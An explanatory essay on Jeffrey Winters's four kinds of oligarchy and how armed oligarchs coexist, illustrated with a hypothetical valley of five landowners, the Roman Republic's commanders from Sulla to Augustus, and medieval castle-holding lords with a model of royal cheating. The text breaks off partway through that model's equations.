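# Warring, Ruling and Civil Oligarchies, and What Lets Armed Oligarchs Coexist

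## The four kinds of oligarchy and how to tell them apart

Oligarchy, from the Greek words for "few" and "to rule", usually means government by a small minority. In many historical cases, the members of that minority kept their own soldiers. Medieval barons, Roman commanders and Mafia bosses could each do ruinous damage to their rivals, which raises the question of why they did not fight all the time. Some coexisted for generations, while others were at war again within a few years of making peace.

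In the book *Oligarchy*, Jeffrey Winters (2011), a political scientist at Northwestern University, sorted oligarchies into four kinds, largely by who controls the weapons: warring, ruling, sultanistic and civil. His cases run from chiefs of about 2300 BC to the present-day United States. The distinction matters for explaining how armed oligarchs coexist, because a truce between armed rivals and a peace under law can both last for decades but depend on different conditions and break down in different ways.

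### What makes someone an oligarch

Winters (2011) thought the concept of oligarchy was poorly defined. In *The Material Foundations of Oligarchy*, the opening chapter of his book, he recalls that James Payne called it a "muddle" as early as 1968, and observes that scholars who write about Filipino, Russian and medieval oligarchs mean almost entirely different things by the word.

His own definitions, which Hägel quotes in a 2012 review for La Vie des idées, are narrower. An oligarch is a person who commands a massive concentration of material resources and can use it to defend or enlarge personal wealth or an exclusive social position. Oligarchy is the politics of wealth defence by such people. Wealth defence covers whatever they do to keep their property from the poor, each other and rulers.

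An oligarch's resources have to be personal, so a chief executive who manages a vast company without owning much of it is not an oligarch, and neither is a powerful politician of modest means. The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* (2020) classes both as elites. Winters and Page's *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009) argues that oligarchs can prevail without holding office, conspiring together or even taking much part in politics. In The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), Winters measures how much wealth counts as "massive" with a material power index. For the United States, he sets the average position of the bottom 90 per cent at one and expresses everyone else's wealth or income as a multiple of it. The weakest American oligarchs score between 125 and 200, and the strongest, by income, just over 10,000.

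This is a deliberate break with a century of elite theory. Robert Michels, an early twentieth-century sociologist, argued that a few people always end up running any complex organisation, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy. In *Conclusions*, the book's last chapter, Winters accepts the observation but calls it a law of elitism rather than oligarchy. Elitism and oligarchy have different remedies. Wider participation weakens an elite whose power comes from its position, but even decades of high turnout can leave large fortunes intact unless voters use their votes to break them up.

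The break also answers an argument that had seemed to rule out oligarchy in democracies. When C. Wright Mills claimed in the 1950s that a "power elite" ran the United States, Robert Dahl and other pluralists replied that powerful Americans disagreed too much to count as a ruling group. Winters grants that the rich are as divided as anyone over abortion or immigration, but he thinks they are united by a common interest in protecting their fortunes from the threats that great wealth attracts, even if they never meet.

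Winters draws on Aristotle, who first defines oligarchy as rule by the few, then defines it by wealth instead, because the rich are few everywhere only by accident. In *Winters, Oligarchy*, a review for medievalists, Meilaender (2012) points out that Aristotle's oligarchy is still a regime, defined by who rules the city and whose idea of justice it follows, whereas Winters's is "a material project, not a method of rule" and can continue under a king, a dictator or an elected parliament.

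### Threats, force and cooperation

The theory centres on threats to oligarchs from three directions. Threats from below come from people without property, such as slaves, tenants, debtors, or voters who want to redistribute wealth. Lateral threats come from other oligarchs, whether a predatory neighbour or a group attacking from abroad. Threats from above come from a strongman or a state strong enough to take the property it protects. Defending against one threat can easily make another worse. For example, a landowner who hires fifty riders to control his tenants also gives his neighbours a reason to hire more.

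Winters (2011), in *Ruling Oligarchies*, writes that people in this position can defend themselves separately or collectively. They can stay fully armed, hire others to fight and partly disarm, or disarm completely in return for a reliable guarantee from a higher authority. The typology's two dimensions come from these choices. One is how far the oligarchs themselves supply the coercion that protects their property, and the other is whether they act individually or through institutions.

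| Kind | Who supplies the force | How the oligarchs act | Threat that weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch, with his own arms | Separately | Other oligarchs |
| Ruling | The oligarchs, from their own men or a force they control jointly | Through a shared governing body | Other oligarchs, and the poor |
| Sultanistic | One strongman | Separately, each through personal ties to the strongman | The strongman |
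| Civil | An impersonal state | Within laws that bind all of them | Taxation by the state |

In a warring oligarchy, each oligarch fights for his own property and rules his own domain. Winters (2011), in *Warring Oligarchies*, argues that warlords came long before the first kingdoms and made some of the earliest claims to private property, though people tend to picture them as the product of a collapsed state. His most recent examples are the feuding families of nineteenth-century Appalachia, including the Hatfields and McCoys.

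A ruling oligarchy has a governing body made up almost entirely of oligarchs. Its offices usually change hands often, so that nobody can use one to dominate the other members. This kind varies more than the others because its members may keep their own fighters or give most of them up. Winters considers the armed version much less stable, and he includes the Mafia commissions in it. He places Athens, the Roman Republic, Venice and Siena among the more durable cases, in which members disarmed more.

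In a sultanistic oligarchy, one oligarch rules and personally protects the property of the others. The others disarm, either because he has overpowered them or because they trust him to protect them. The arrangement lasts only while he does so and they stay disarmed. The modern examples are Indonesia under Suharto and the Philippines under Marcos.

Civil oligarchy is the only kind that needs a modern state. Winters (2011), in *Civil Oligarchies*, gives it four distinguishing features: every oligarch is fully disarmed, an armed state supplies all the coercion, no oligarch rules as an oligarch, and impersonal bureaucratic institutions run the state. The state enforces property as a right, whereas in the other kinds of oligarchy owners enforce their own claims to it. The rich are left to worry mainly about taxes, and they spend their money on lawyers and lobbyists to protect their incomes. Winters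 chose his two examples, the United States and Singapore, partly because they differ sharply in how democratic they are.

Winters also divides oligarchs into wild and tamed, a distinction that does not match the table exactly. Wild oligarchs enforce their claims themselves, while tamed ones are under some restraint from institutions, a strongman or the law. In *Who will tame the oligarchs?*, an article on Indonesia, his test is whether they submit to a higher authority. He insists that elections have little to do with it, because a dictator can tame oligarchs and a working democracy can fail to.

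### Four tests, and a valley with five landowners

Winters's variables yield four questions that anyone can put to a new case.

- Who pays the armed men?
- Whom do they obey when two orders conflict?
- Can a shared body punish one of its own members and make the punishment stick?
- Can one person overrule all the others?

Who pays the armed men and whom they obey are separate questions, because armed men often don't obey the people who pay them. Taxpayers fund an army that would never take orders from them, and an employer may discover in a crisis that his guards are loyal to their captain. When the two answers differ, obedience is the better guide to which kind of oligarchy it is.

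Suppose five landowners divide a valley equally. Each uses his harvest to pay a hundred armed men who obey only him. The landowners have no council, and none of them can give orders to another. This is a warring oligarchy, and it remains one even if they have not fought for ten years.

If Ames storms Boyle's house and loses sixty of his hundred men, he will hold two estates with forty men, while three neighbours have a hundred each. Any one of them could then take both estates from him, so he doesn't attack. This is mutual deterrence, peace that lasts because each side expects to lose by attacking. It depends heavily on how many men the attacker expects to lose. If Ames could surprise Boyle and lose only ten men, he could use Boyle's harvest to hire a hundred more, giving him 190. He would then outnumber each remaining neighbour nearly two to one. All five can work this out, so each would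 have a reason to strike before somebody else did.

If the same five landowners set up a council and agree to march together against any member who attacks another, the valley becomes a ruling oligarchy of the armed sort. They still pay and command their own men, but a shared body can now punish a member. An attacker with a hundred men would face four hundred. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the other four sending their men. With one secret ally, the attacker has two hundred men against three hundred, and if one more landowner stays out, the sides are equal.

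The landowners see the problem and pool their forces. Each keeps ten men at his house and sends ninety to a common guard of 450, which a different landowner commands every year. The valley is still a ruling oligarchy, since the five govern it together, but its members are now partly disarmed, and none can defy the council with ten men. Most of the danger now comes from whoever commands the guard.

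Then Ames's year runs out and he refuses to hand over the command. Every landowner pays what he paid before, but the answers to the other three questions have changed. The guard now obeys Ames alone, the council can no longer punish him, and he can overrule the other four. The oligarchy is now sultanistic. Ames sends home the men the other four still have, settles their disputes himself and leaves them their estates as long as they give him no trouble. Boyle is now safe from Cole but has no protection against Ames.

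Finally, suppose Ames dies and the guard passes to salaried officers who take their orders from judges, under a written code, and would arrest any landowner who broke it, including Ames's heir. All the landowners are now disarmed, and no person can overrule the law. The valley has become a civil oligarchy, and its richest families hire accountants to reduce what they owe for the guard's upkeep. It would still be a civil oligarchy if the tenants could vote, unless they voted to divide up the estates.

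The sequence need not run in this order, and it can reverse. If the levy fails and the guard goes unpaid, the landowners will start hiring armed men again. Winters notes in The American Interest that wealthy people re-arm or hire private militias whenever modern states fail to protect property.

Real cases are harder to place. Winters calls Indonesia since Suharto's fall an untamed ruling oligarchy, although by his own account its oligarchs have no private armies. By the table, disarmed oligarchs with no strongman above them should be in a civil oligarchy. The question about obedience partly resolves this. Winters describes a legal system that works routinely for ordinary Indonesians but that the richest can buy, from the police up to the judges. If the police will act for whoever pays them, the oligarchs do command force indirectly. That explains why he calls the oligarchy untamed better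 than why he calls it ruling. In the review *Power politics*, Mietzner, a specialist on Indonesia, finds little evidence in Winters's book that oligarchs rule the country, as distinct from having a strong position in it. The tests do not support Winters on that point either, because they require a shared body through which the oligarchs govern, and rich men who compete through rival parties do not obviously have one.

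### Where critics find the typology weak

The most basic complaint, made by Hägel in La Vie des idées, is that Winters assumes without proof that all oligarchs are out to defend wealth. Wealth and power went together among the early chiefs of Denmark, Peru and Hawaii, but the chiefs may have gathered wealth to keep power and stay alive, rather than sought power to keep wealth. Athens fits awkwardly too, since many of its wealthiest residents were foreigners without citizenship and its richest citizens had to pay for the city's wars. Mietzner adds that the account leaves out ideology, a serious gap in a country where people disagree over the place of Islam in the state. De Gruyter's *What the Study of Oligarchs can teach Leaders today*, which introduces the work of David Lingelbach and Valentina Rodríguez Guerra, gives a rival definition that includes both motives. It defines oligarchs as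 people who use wealth to gain power and power to protect and expand wealth.

Winters can partly defend himself with his own wording, since "exclusive social position" covers people who fight for rank. The classification also does not need the motive, because one can find out who commands a guard without knowing what the commander wants. His account of disarmament is harder to defend. In it, the rich give up their weapons in exchange for secure property, but someone who enjoys command for its own sake would refuse that bargain however good the guarantee. The critics are right on this point, and it limits what the theory can predict about any particular ruler.

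A second gap, which Winters acknowledges, is that he has no theory of when one kind of oligarchy turns into another. Hägel thinks Winters could have borrowed from political economy. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, argue that elites accept mass democracy more readily once their wealth has moved from immobile assets, such as land, into forms that are harder to redistribute. Meilaender notes that the book does follow two transitions closely, from the Roman Republic to Augustus and from Suharto to what came after him. The book also suggests a rough rule, that an arrangement lasts while whoever supplies the force keeps property safe, and that when he stops, the rich look for another protector or arm themselves.

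This gives a condition for breakdown but no way to predict what follows. When Ames died, his guard might equally have split up among five captains, gone back to the council or obeyed his son. The typology names each outcome but gives no probabilities. Estimating them requires information it leaves out, such as how easy a surprise attack is and whether the guard's officers trust one another.

Hägel also asks what would count as a society that is not an oligarchy. If every country with very rich people qualifies, the label is not very informative, and he would prefer to speak of "oligarchic elements" in democracies where the rich merely get their way on taxes. In an interview, FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters said that there were no oligarchs before concentrated wealth appeared on a significant scale, and that many societies have existed without it. His article on Indonesia gives a more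 recent example of a society without oligarchs. Under Dutch colonial rule, he writes, the country had elites but no oligarchs, and its modern oligarchs first arose under Suharto. Some societies therefore fall outside his definition, though few present-day countries do. Calling a present-day country an oligarchy means only that it contains great fortunes whose owners defend them, so it is more informative to say which of the four kinds it is.

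Because Winters bases his theory on wealth, he also gives little weight to other sources of power. R. William Liddle makes this objection in Ford and Pepinsky's *Beyond Oligarchy* (2014), a collection of essays on Indonesia, where he lists organisation, information, status and knowledge among the resources that the theory plays down. Armed force is a harder case. In the FORO interview, Winters classes warlords, dictators and the heads of drug cartels as elites. A general with ten thousand loyal soldiers but little wealth is therefore not an oligarch, even if he could ruin every oligarch in the country. Winters's chapter on warring oligarchies suggests how the two categories are connected, since the early warlords became oligarchs by claiming property and concentrating it in their own hands. A commander who wins will usually become rich enough to meet the definition before long, but he will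 have commanded soldiers before he had the fortune.

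## The Roman Republic: shared command and an unarmed city, 509–27 BC

According to tradition, the Romans drove out their last king in 509 BC and gave his powers to two magistrates, later called consuls, whom the citizens elected every year. These powers, called *imperium*, covered judging disputes and leading armies. Greek cities usually divided such powers among several officials, but the Romans kept them together, so they had to restrain the men who held them in other ways (Devereaux 2023, *Collections*).

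Those restraints mattered because consuls commanded armies. In the third and second centuries BC, each consul went to war with about 20,000 men, roughly half Romans and half Italian allies, and had almost unlimited authority over them in the field. Most consuls came from a small group of rich families that competed fiercely for the office. Yet the Republic lasted more than four hundred years before a consul led his army against Rome.

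### How the rules divided command

Rome always had two consuls, and each could veto any act of the other. This stopped a consul from using his year in office to pass laws that would keep him in power. A consul had to deliver his veto in person, so blocking a determined colleague meant following him around the city every day. If one consul died, the survivor held an election for a replacement. If both died, an official called an *interrex* took over, whose only power was to hold the election. The veto was of little use on campaign, because each consul normally led a separate army. But a consul who rebelled there would probably have had to fight his colleague, who had about as many men.

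A consul served for one year and normally waited about ten before standing again. He had little time to win over an army before his soldiers began taking orders from somebody else. Nobody could prosecute him while he held office, but his enemies could charge him as soon as he left it. From 149 BC, a permanent court heard cases against governors accused of extorting money from their provinces.

The Senate, a body of about 300 former office-holders who sat for life, decided which war each consul would fight and how many troops he would have. A consul could not draft men without the Senate's consent, and treasury officials released money only on its instructions. This kept a commander from picking a rich target and building up an army to attack it. Devereaux mentions two exceptions. A consul could accept volunteers, and he could spend private money if he found any. Ambitious men later used these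 exceptions to raise their own armies.

The *pomerium* was a sacred boundary around the city. Outside it, a commander could flog or execute his own soldiers, but inside it a citizen facing either punishment could appeal to the people. The tribunes, officials elected by the common citizens, could also block almost anything a magistrate did there. A general returning from a province lost his command if he crossed the boundary, and his soldiers could enter under arms only for a triumph, the official victory parade. Voters and senators could therefore choose the next commander without an army present. In 60 BC Julius Caesar was waiting outside the boundary for a triumph when his opponents in the Senate blocked his request to stand for consul from there, so he gave up the triumph and entered the city.

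According to Hägel's summary in *La Vie des idées*, Winters thinks these arrangements mainly served to stop any one oligarch from ruling alone, while all of them went on protecting estates worked by slaves. The rules fit that reading well, since they put few limits on what the rich as a group could do with an army but strict limits on how long any one of them could command it, with how many men, and how close to Rome. Syme similarly says in *Oligarchy at Rome* that the fixed sequence of offices and the minimum age for each enforced equality within the aristocracy.

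The career of Scipio Africanus, who defeated Hannibal, shows how well this could work. He commanded armies almost continuously from 210 to 201 BC, the longest run Devereaux can think of in the period. When his enemies later attacked him and his family in the courts, he did not call on his old soldiers. He retired to a small coastal town in 184 BC and died there, bitter at his treatment. Pollock (2014), in *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC*, suggests that the attacks were part of a wider effort to reduce the influence of the most powerful magistrates to a normal level.

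Some scholars object to calling the Republic an oligarchy. Matsusaka (2026) classifies it as a democracy. Morstein-Marx, in the *Introduction* to a study of Caesar, counts more than thirty occasions between 140 and 50 BC when the voters passed popular laws against a strong consensus in the Senate. Winters can accept both points, since oligarchs as he defines them can defend their wealth under any form of government. But the voters' role weakens the idea that rich Romans kept the peace among themselves unaided. Rivals for a command could accept the voters' decision more easily because neither had imposed it on the other. The voters could also take a command away from the man the Senate had given it to, and in 88 BC this set off the first march on Rome.

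### Soldiers who followed their general

The rules suited a small city that fought near home. In 327 BC, the consul Publilius Philo was besieging Naples when his year in office ended, and the Romans extended his command to let him continue the siege. For a long time such extensions were short. Scipio Aemilianus needed only one extra year to destroy Carthage. But by the first century BC, Rome was fighting long wars far away. Pompey held one eastern command after another from 67 to 62, and Caesar spent eight years in Gaul. Their soldiers served for years under one man, with no colleague of equal rank nearby to check him.

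The usual explanation for what followed, given in Smithsonian Magazine, is that poor soldiers came to rely on their commanders for loot, bonuses and land, and shifted their loyalty to them. Many accounts trace this to 107 BC, when the consul Marius enrolled citizens who owned no property. Specialists have largely abandoned the idea that Marius transformed the army, as Devereaux notes in *The Marian Reforms Weren't a Thing* (2023). Pollock argues that poor men had long served in large numbers and that soldiers had always expected to profit from war, yet neither had produced a rebel army before.

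Money still mattered, because the Republic had no regular pension for veterans. A general who wanted land for his men had to get a special law passed, and if he fell from power, they could expect little. Pollock objects that this had been more or less true for generations, so it cannot explain why an army first marched on Rome in 88 BC.

That year the consul Sulla was preparing to lead an army against Mithridates, a king in what is now northern Turkey. A tribune persuaded the assembly to give the command to Marius instead. Sulla went to his legions outside Nola, near Naples, and told them what had happened. They stoned the officers Marius had sent to take over and urged Sulla to lead them to Rome. All but one of his senior officers refused to go with him.

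Pollock thinks several causes combined that day. The soldiers had just fought a war against Rome's own Italian allies, which made fighting fellow citizens less shocking. Roman armies had a tradition of disobedience over political grievances. Political violence had become common since 133 BC, when senators and their supporters killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus over his plan to share out public land. Finally, it was unclear who spoke for the state, because Sulla was a lawfully elected consul and Marius had the assembly's vote. The men at Nola had two conflicting orders, each with some claim to be legal, and they followed the one from the general they knew. The officers' refusal supports Pollock, because it suggests that the soldiers had a real choice.

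*The support of the legionaries to the political ambitions of their imperatores* reaches a similar conclusion about the later civil wars. It describes the legions as still a citizen militia, whose men did not automatically follow a commander and could mutiny to get what they wanted. A general therefore had to keep persuading his army, and a rival could try to persuade it too.

After 88 BC, every commander knew that soldiers might cross the boundary if he asked them. Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, describes faction leaders who refused to disband troops the people had entrusted to them, and others who raised troops without public authority. Pompey raised troops without such authority in 83 BC, when he was about 23 and had held no office. He recruited three legions in a region where his family owned land and took them to join Sulla in a second civil war.

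Sulla won that war, made himself dictator and had many of his opponents killed. He tried to rebuild the old system, enlarging the Senate to 600 members and making it treason for a governor to take his army out of his province without permission. He then resigned, which astonished Appian. But the Senate was less able to enforce anything. Syme estimates that about 25 former consuls were normally alive to guide it, but in 81 BC, after the wars, Sulla found only four. When two generals with armies put pressure on the government ten years later, there were about a dozen, some of them elderly.

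### Pompey, Caesar and an offer to disarm

The old rules broke down gradually. When Pompey landed in Italy with his eastern army in 62 BC, many Romans expected another Sulla, but he sent the soldiers home. The Senate then delayed granting land to his veterans. Pompey turned to Caesar and Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, and the three made the private pact that historians call the First Triumvirate. As consul in 59 BC, Caesar got the veterans their land and obtained the command in Gaul. Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia.

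The pact held while each man needed something the others could provide. Julia died in 54 BC, and Crassus died the next year fighting the Parthians, Rome's main eastern rivals. This left Caesar and Pompey facing each other, with nobody strong enough to stand between them.

Appian reports that when the Senate ordered Caesar to give up his army, he proposed that he and Pompey either both keep their forces, so that neither had to fear the other, or both give them up. Either option could have worked in principle, the first as mutual deterrence and the second as a return to the old rules. In December 50 BC the Senate voted 370 to 22 for both men to disarm. One of the consuls ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend Italy.

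Caesar and Pompey could have disarmed together only if each trusted the other to do it, because no neutral force could make sure that they did. On the usual account, Caesar also feared prosecution once he became a private citizen. If so, the rule that had made consuls answer for their conduct now gave him a reason to keep his army. He invaded Italy in January 49 BC, defeated Pompey and became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him in March 44 BC.

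### Three armies and an island, 43 BC

In his will, Caesar adopted his great-nephew Octavian, who was eighteen and held no office. That autumn, Octavian used his own money and loans to raise an army from Caesar's veterans. Mark Antony, then consul, offered 100 denarii a man to the legions he had brought from Macedonia. Octavian was paying 500, and two of Antony's legions changed sides. The Senate backed Octavian against Antony, but both consuls of 43 BC died in the fighting. Octavian took over much of their army, marched on Rome and had himself elected consul at nineteen.

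Octavian then made terms with Antony and with Lepidus, the governor of southern Gaul and part of Spain. They met on a river island near Bologna. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, which reproduces Appian's account, describes the precautions. Octavian and Antony each brought five legions, stationed them opposite each other and advanced to the bridges with 300 men. Lepidus went ahead, searched the island and waved his cloak to show that it was safe. The other two left their escorts on the bridges, and the three men talked for two days.

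During the meeting, the island served the same purpose as Rome's *pomerium*, giving armed rivals a place to bargain without soldiers beside them. This arrangement depended on ten legions within sight of each other, rather than on the law and religion that had upheld the old boundary. The three men agreed to share power over the state for five years, to make this official by law, and to divide the western provinces. Brutus and Cassius, who had led the plot against Caesar, held the East.

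| Settlement | Antony | Octavian | Lepidus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The island, 43 BC | Most of Gaul, including northern Italy | Africa, Sicily and Sardinia | Southern Gaul and Spain |
| After Philippi, 42 BC | Gaul beyond the Alps, and the task of settling the East | Spain, Sardinia and Sicily | Nothing at first, then Africa |
| Brundisium, 40 BC | The East | The West, including Gaul | Africa |
| After the war in Sicily, 36 BC | The East | The whole West, including Africa | Nothing |

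They also drew up lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Appian writes that they gave up even friends and brothers to one another. The lists raised money, removed opponents, and probably made it harder for any of the three to go back to the Senate's side. The triumvirs had promised the soldiers the land of eighteen Italian towns. The soldiers wanted the peace to last and asked for a marriage to seal it, so Octavian became engaged to Antony's stepdaughter Clodia.

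The army of Brutus and Cassius, however, had been the strongest thing holding the three together. Antony and Octavian destroyed it at Philippi, in northern Greece, in October 42 BC, and within a year they were quarrelling. Octavian had the unpopular job of evicting Italian farmers to give their land to veterans. Antony's brother Lucius and wife Fulvia led a revolt, which Octavian ended by starving the city of Perusia into surrender. He had already sent Clodia back to Fulvia, her mother. According to Appian, other generals on Antony's side still had about thirteen legions, but they retreated to the coast instead of fighting on. When Antony's governor in Gaul died in the summer of 40 BC, Octavian took over his legions.

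**Brundisium, 40 BC.** Antony sailed back to Italy, found the port of Brundisium closed to him and besieged it. Some fighting followed, but many soldiers on both sides had served together under Caesar and at Philippi and did not want a war, so the two armies pressed their leaders to settle. Cocceius, a friend of both Antony and Octavian, carried arguments between them. In *Civil Wars*, Octavian complains about Antony's alliance with Ahenobarbus, an admiral who had burned Octavian's ships, and Cocceius replies that Ahenobarbus took no part in Caesar's murder.

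The two men divided their lands along a line through Scodra, in modern Albania. Antony, whose wife Fulvia had recently died, married Octavian's sister Octavia. The agreement held because the soldiers had insisted on it and because the two men's territories were now far apart. Its weakness was that Antony depended on Octavian's goodwill for Roman soldiers. Both men were to recruit in Italy, but only Octavian lived there, and in practice Antony got few recruits.

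Pompey's son Sextus held Sicily with a fleet and was cutting off Rome's grain. Hunger in Rome forced the triumvirs to make peace with him at Misenum in 39 BC. They left him his islands and promised him the Peloponnese in exchange for an end to the blockade. The deal collapsed when Antony would not hand over the Peloponnese. Octavian went to war with Sextus and lost much of his own fleet.

In 37 BC, Octavian needed ships, and Antony needed Italian soldiers for a war against Parthia. Antony arrived at Tarentum with 300 ships and a list of grievances, but Octavia persuaded the two to meet. They extended the triumvirate for five years and agreed to exchange 120 of Antony's ships for about 20,000 of Octavian's soldiers. Antony delivered the ships at once, but Octavian was to send the men later. After that, the peace depended on Octavian still needing Antony's help.

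That need ended in September 36 BC, when Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet. Octavian never sent the 20,000 men. In 35 BC Octavia travelled east with 2,000, and Antony told her to go home. If the two sides had exchanged ships and soldiers in stages, Octavian would have had less chance to cheat.

**The removal of Lepidus, 36 BC.** Lepidus had brought an army from Africa to help against Sextus. When Sextus's troops in Sicily surrendered to him, he had 22 legions, more than four times as many as Octavian had brought to the island near Bologna, and he claimed Sicily. Octavian went into his camp with a small escort and appealed to the soldiers, who would not fight for Lepidus and deserted him in large numbers. Lepidus had to beg for his life. He kept only the office of chief priest and lived under watch for more than twenty years.

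Common enemies and reluctant soldiers explain the triumvirates' years of peace better than the number of rulers does. Both triumvirates ended in war some years after losing a member, but this is thin evidence that three armed rulers are safer than two. Antony and Octavian nearly went to war at Brundisium while Lepidus was still in office, and he was too weak to restrain either of them.

**Actium, 31 BC.** Distance and separate wars kept Antony and Octavian apart for a while. Antony fought the Parthians and lost heavily, while Octavian campaigned across the Adriatic. But Antony gave eastern lands to Cleopatra, queen of Egypt, and her children, and recognised her eldest son as Caesar's. This threatened Octavian, whose hold on Caesar's veterans rested largely on being Caesar's heir. The triumvirs' legal term ran out at the end of 33 BC, and Antony divorced Octavia the next year, ending the last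 personal tie. Octavian declared war on Cleopatra, which let him present a civil war as a foreign one.

Octavian's fleet trapped Antony's at Actium, on the west coast of Greece, and defeated it in September 31 BC. Antony's land army, which had hardly fought, negotiated for about a week and then went over to Octavian.

### Did the Republic have to fall?

Hölkeskamp traces Christian Meier's influence on the field in *Politics and Power in the Roman Republic* (2025). Meier held that by Caesar's time nobody could have stopped the Republic's decline, because Rome's leaders could not imagine the reforms they needed. Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty argue instead in *How republics die* (2025) that those leaders deliberately resisted reform, which implies that they could have accepted it.

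Erich Gruen went further in 1974, arguing that the Republic was not dying in 50 BC and that civil war caused its fall rather than the reverse. Michael Crawford answered that hindsight is what historians have to offer, since only the outcome shows which earlier events were important. Ernst Badian, responding in 1990 to Meier's book on Caesar, suggested that if luck had gone the other way, scholars might now be explaining why monarchy could never have taken hold at Rome.

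Morstein-Marx, who recounts these arguments, sides with those who stress chance. He points to James Harrington, an English writer who argued in 1656 that changes in landownership had made England unfit for monarchy. Charles II returned as king four years later. Morstein-Marx thinks the wars of 49 to 31 BC were destructive enough to end the Republic by themselves, because each led to the next. Caesar's murder, for example, left his veterans and his heir wanting revenge.

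The history of the armies suggests an answer somewhere between the two. Commanders led troops against Rome in 88, 87, 82, 49 and 43 BC, which is too often to be bad luck. Pollock, too, thinks that political intervention by the legions was almost inevitable after Nola. Yet Pompey disbanded his army in 62 BC when he could have kept it, and the Senate voted overwhelmingly for a joint disarmament weeks before the war of 49. By then, peace depended on every major commander choosing to give up his army. One of them was likely to refuse eventually, but it did not have to be Caesar or happen in 49.

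The Senate could also have made that choice easier by giving veterans regular pensions from the treasury, so that they did not need a victorious general to look after them. Romans could conceive of such pensions, since Augustus later introduced them. This favours Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty over Meier, though if Pollock is right about the soldiers' motives, pensions alone might not have been enough.

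### Augustus

In January 27 BC Octavian formally returned the state to the Senate and people, and the Senate gave him the name Augustus. It also gave him Spain, Gaul and Syria to govern for ten years, and he already controlled Egypt. Most of the legions were stationed in these provinces. Romans still elected two consuls every year, and senators still governed the quieter provinces. The rich who had not lost their estates in the wars kept them. Meilaender notes that Winters treats this as a change from a ruling oligarchy to a sultanistic one, with Augustus as the strongman.

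Augustus tied the soldiers' loyalty to himself. He cut the army from about 60 legions to 28 and had the troops swear their oath to him. In AD 6 he set up a military treasury to pay discharge bonuses. He started it with 170 million sesterces of his own money and funded it afterwards from taxes on inheritances and auctions. Veterans no longer needed their own general to win a political fight before they could retire. A governor who wanted to rebel would have had to outbid the emperor for the troops, as Augustus, then called Octavian, had once outbid Antony.

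After 19 BC, no general from outside Augustus's family led his soldiers through Rome in triumph. Augustus kept a permanent guard of several thousand men in Italy and quartered part of it inside Rome.

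## Castles and feuds: armed lords under a weak king, 900–1500

Augustus's settlement depended on taxes, which let the emperor pay the soldiers himself. The kings who took over the western half of the empire in the fifth century inherited the idea of ruling through appointed officials but had few people left who could do the paperwork. According to ACOUP's *Teaching Paradox, Crusader Kings III, Part IIa* (2022), they used gifts to get large landowners to do some of the governing instead.

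By about 1000, many great landowners had their own soldiers, courts and fortified houses, and the king of France was often weaker than the strongest of them. In Winters's terms this was close to a warring oligarchy, because each lord paid and commanded his own men and nobody could reliably overrule him. Yet some such kingdoms lasted for centuries under kings who could not have beaten all their barons together.

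### How lords came to hold the castles

Charlemagne's family, the Carolingians, restored a good deal of royal authority in the eighth century. Their counts were officials whom the king could dismiss, and their armies drew heavily on part-time soldiers from the free population. But the empire had no solid tax system. Desierto and Koyama (2026) write in *Castles* that it relied on conquest and booty and broke up once the conquests stopped. Raiders made things worse, because a royal army could not defend every region at once. From about 800, Scandinavians came up the rivers in longships, and Magyar horsemen later rode hundreds of miles from the Hungarian plain.

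Local strongpoints worked better, because they could hold raiders up until help came. A king could control them himself, as Alfred the Great, who ruled from 871 to 899, did with the network of fortified towns he built in England. Royal government was weaker on the Continent, and local lords took command there. The office of count became hereditary during the ninth and tenth centuries. Private castles then spread across western Europe, especially in the eleventh and twelfth centuries.

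A castle was a lord's fortified home, with high walls, a ditch and a keep. It only had to survive a siege of a few months. A small garrison could hold it, enemies hesitated to occupy the land around it, and its owner could ride out to raid. Zmora, in *The Feud in Early Modern Germany* (2011), quotes the fifteenth-century diplomat Philippe de Commynes, who was amazed that a German with one servant would defy a whole city because he could retreat to a small castle on a rock with twenty or thirty horsemen.

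Historians used to call this order feudalism, but many now avoid the word. Elizabeth Brown attacked it in 1974 in "The Tyranny of a Construct", and Devereaux explains the objection in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024*. The word combines a political system, in which lords held land in return for military service, with an economic system of large estates and with serfdom, the legal status that tied farmers to the land. The three coincided for only a few hundred years, and only in parts of Europe. Hereditary lordships appeared in the ninth and tenth centuries, and armies raised through lords were dying out in the 1400s, so the common dates for feudalism, 500 to 1500, are too broad.

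Desierto and Koyama keep the word, mainly to mean that many lords had their own military power. This narrower meaning avoids most of the trouble, since nobody doubts that lords had soldiers and walls. But it does not justify assuming that private armies, great estates and serfdom rose and fell together.

### When it pays a king to cheat

Desierto and Koyama argue that private castles helped kings hold larger realms, because a baron with a castle had more reason to trust the king's promises. Social scientists have usually seen such castles as a sign of a weak state.

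In their model, a king wants to unite barons under his rule. Each baron has resources *e*, and his castle protects a part of them, *c*, which includes whatever lies inside or near its walls. While he belongs to the realm, he puts all of *e* at the king's disposal. In return he gets the smallest share of the realm's total resources that he will accept. The barons' shares add up to less than the whole, so the king always keeps something. No court can enforce the bargain. If the king cuts a baron's share, the baron can rebel, but he can take back only *c*.

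The king approaches the barons one at a time. He can give each newcomer a share out of his own portion, which keeps everyone loyal, or take it from barons who have already joined, which makes them rebel. The newcomer sees what the king has done and then joins or fights. If he fights and wins, he stays independent and keeps everything he has, but if he loses, he has to join anyway.

Suppose a single baron pledges 10 and the king owes him 3. An honest king keeps 7. If the king cheats and the castle lets the baron take back 8, the king is left with 2, which is 5 less than if he had been honest. If the baron can take back only 2, the king is left with 8, which is 1 more. Cheating and honesty leave the king equally well off when the castle protects exactly 3, the amount he owes.

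The general condition follows from the model's equations. Let *K* be the king's share after he has paid every baron, *r* the share he could seize from existing members, *E* the realm's total resources and *C* the amount that rebels would withdraw. When the newcomer joins peacefully, the king does at least as well by keeping his word if

*K* × *E* ≥ (*K* + *r*) × (*E* − *C*), or equivalently *C* ≥ *rE* / (*K* + *r*).

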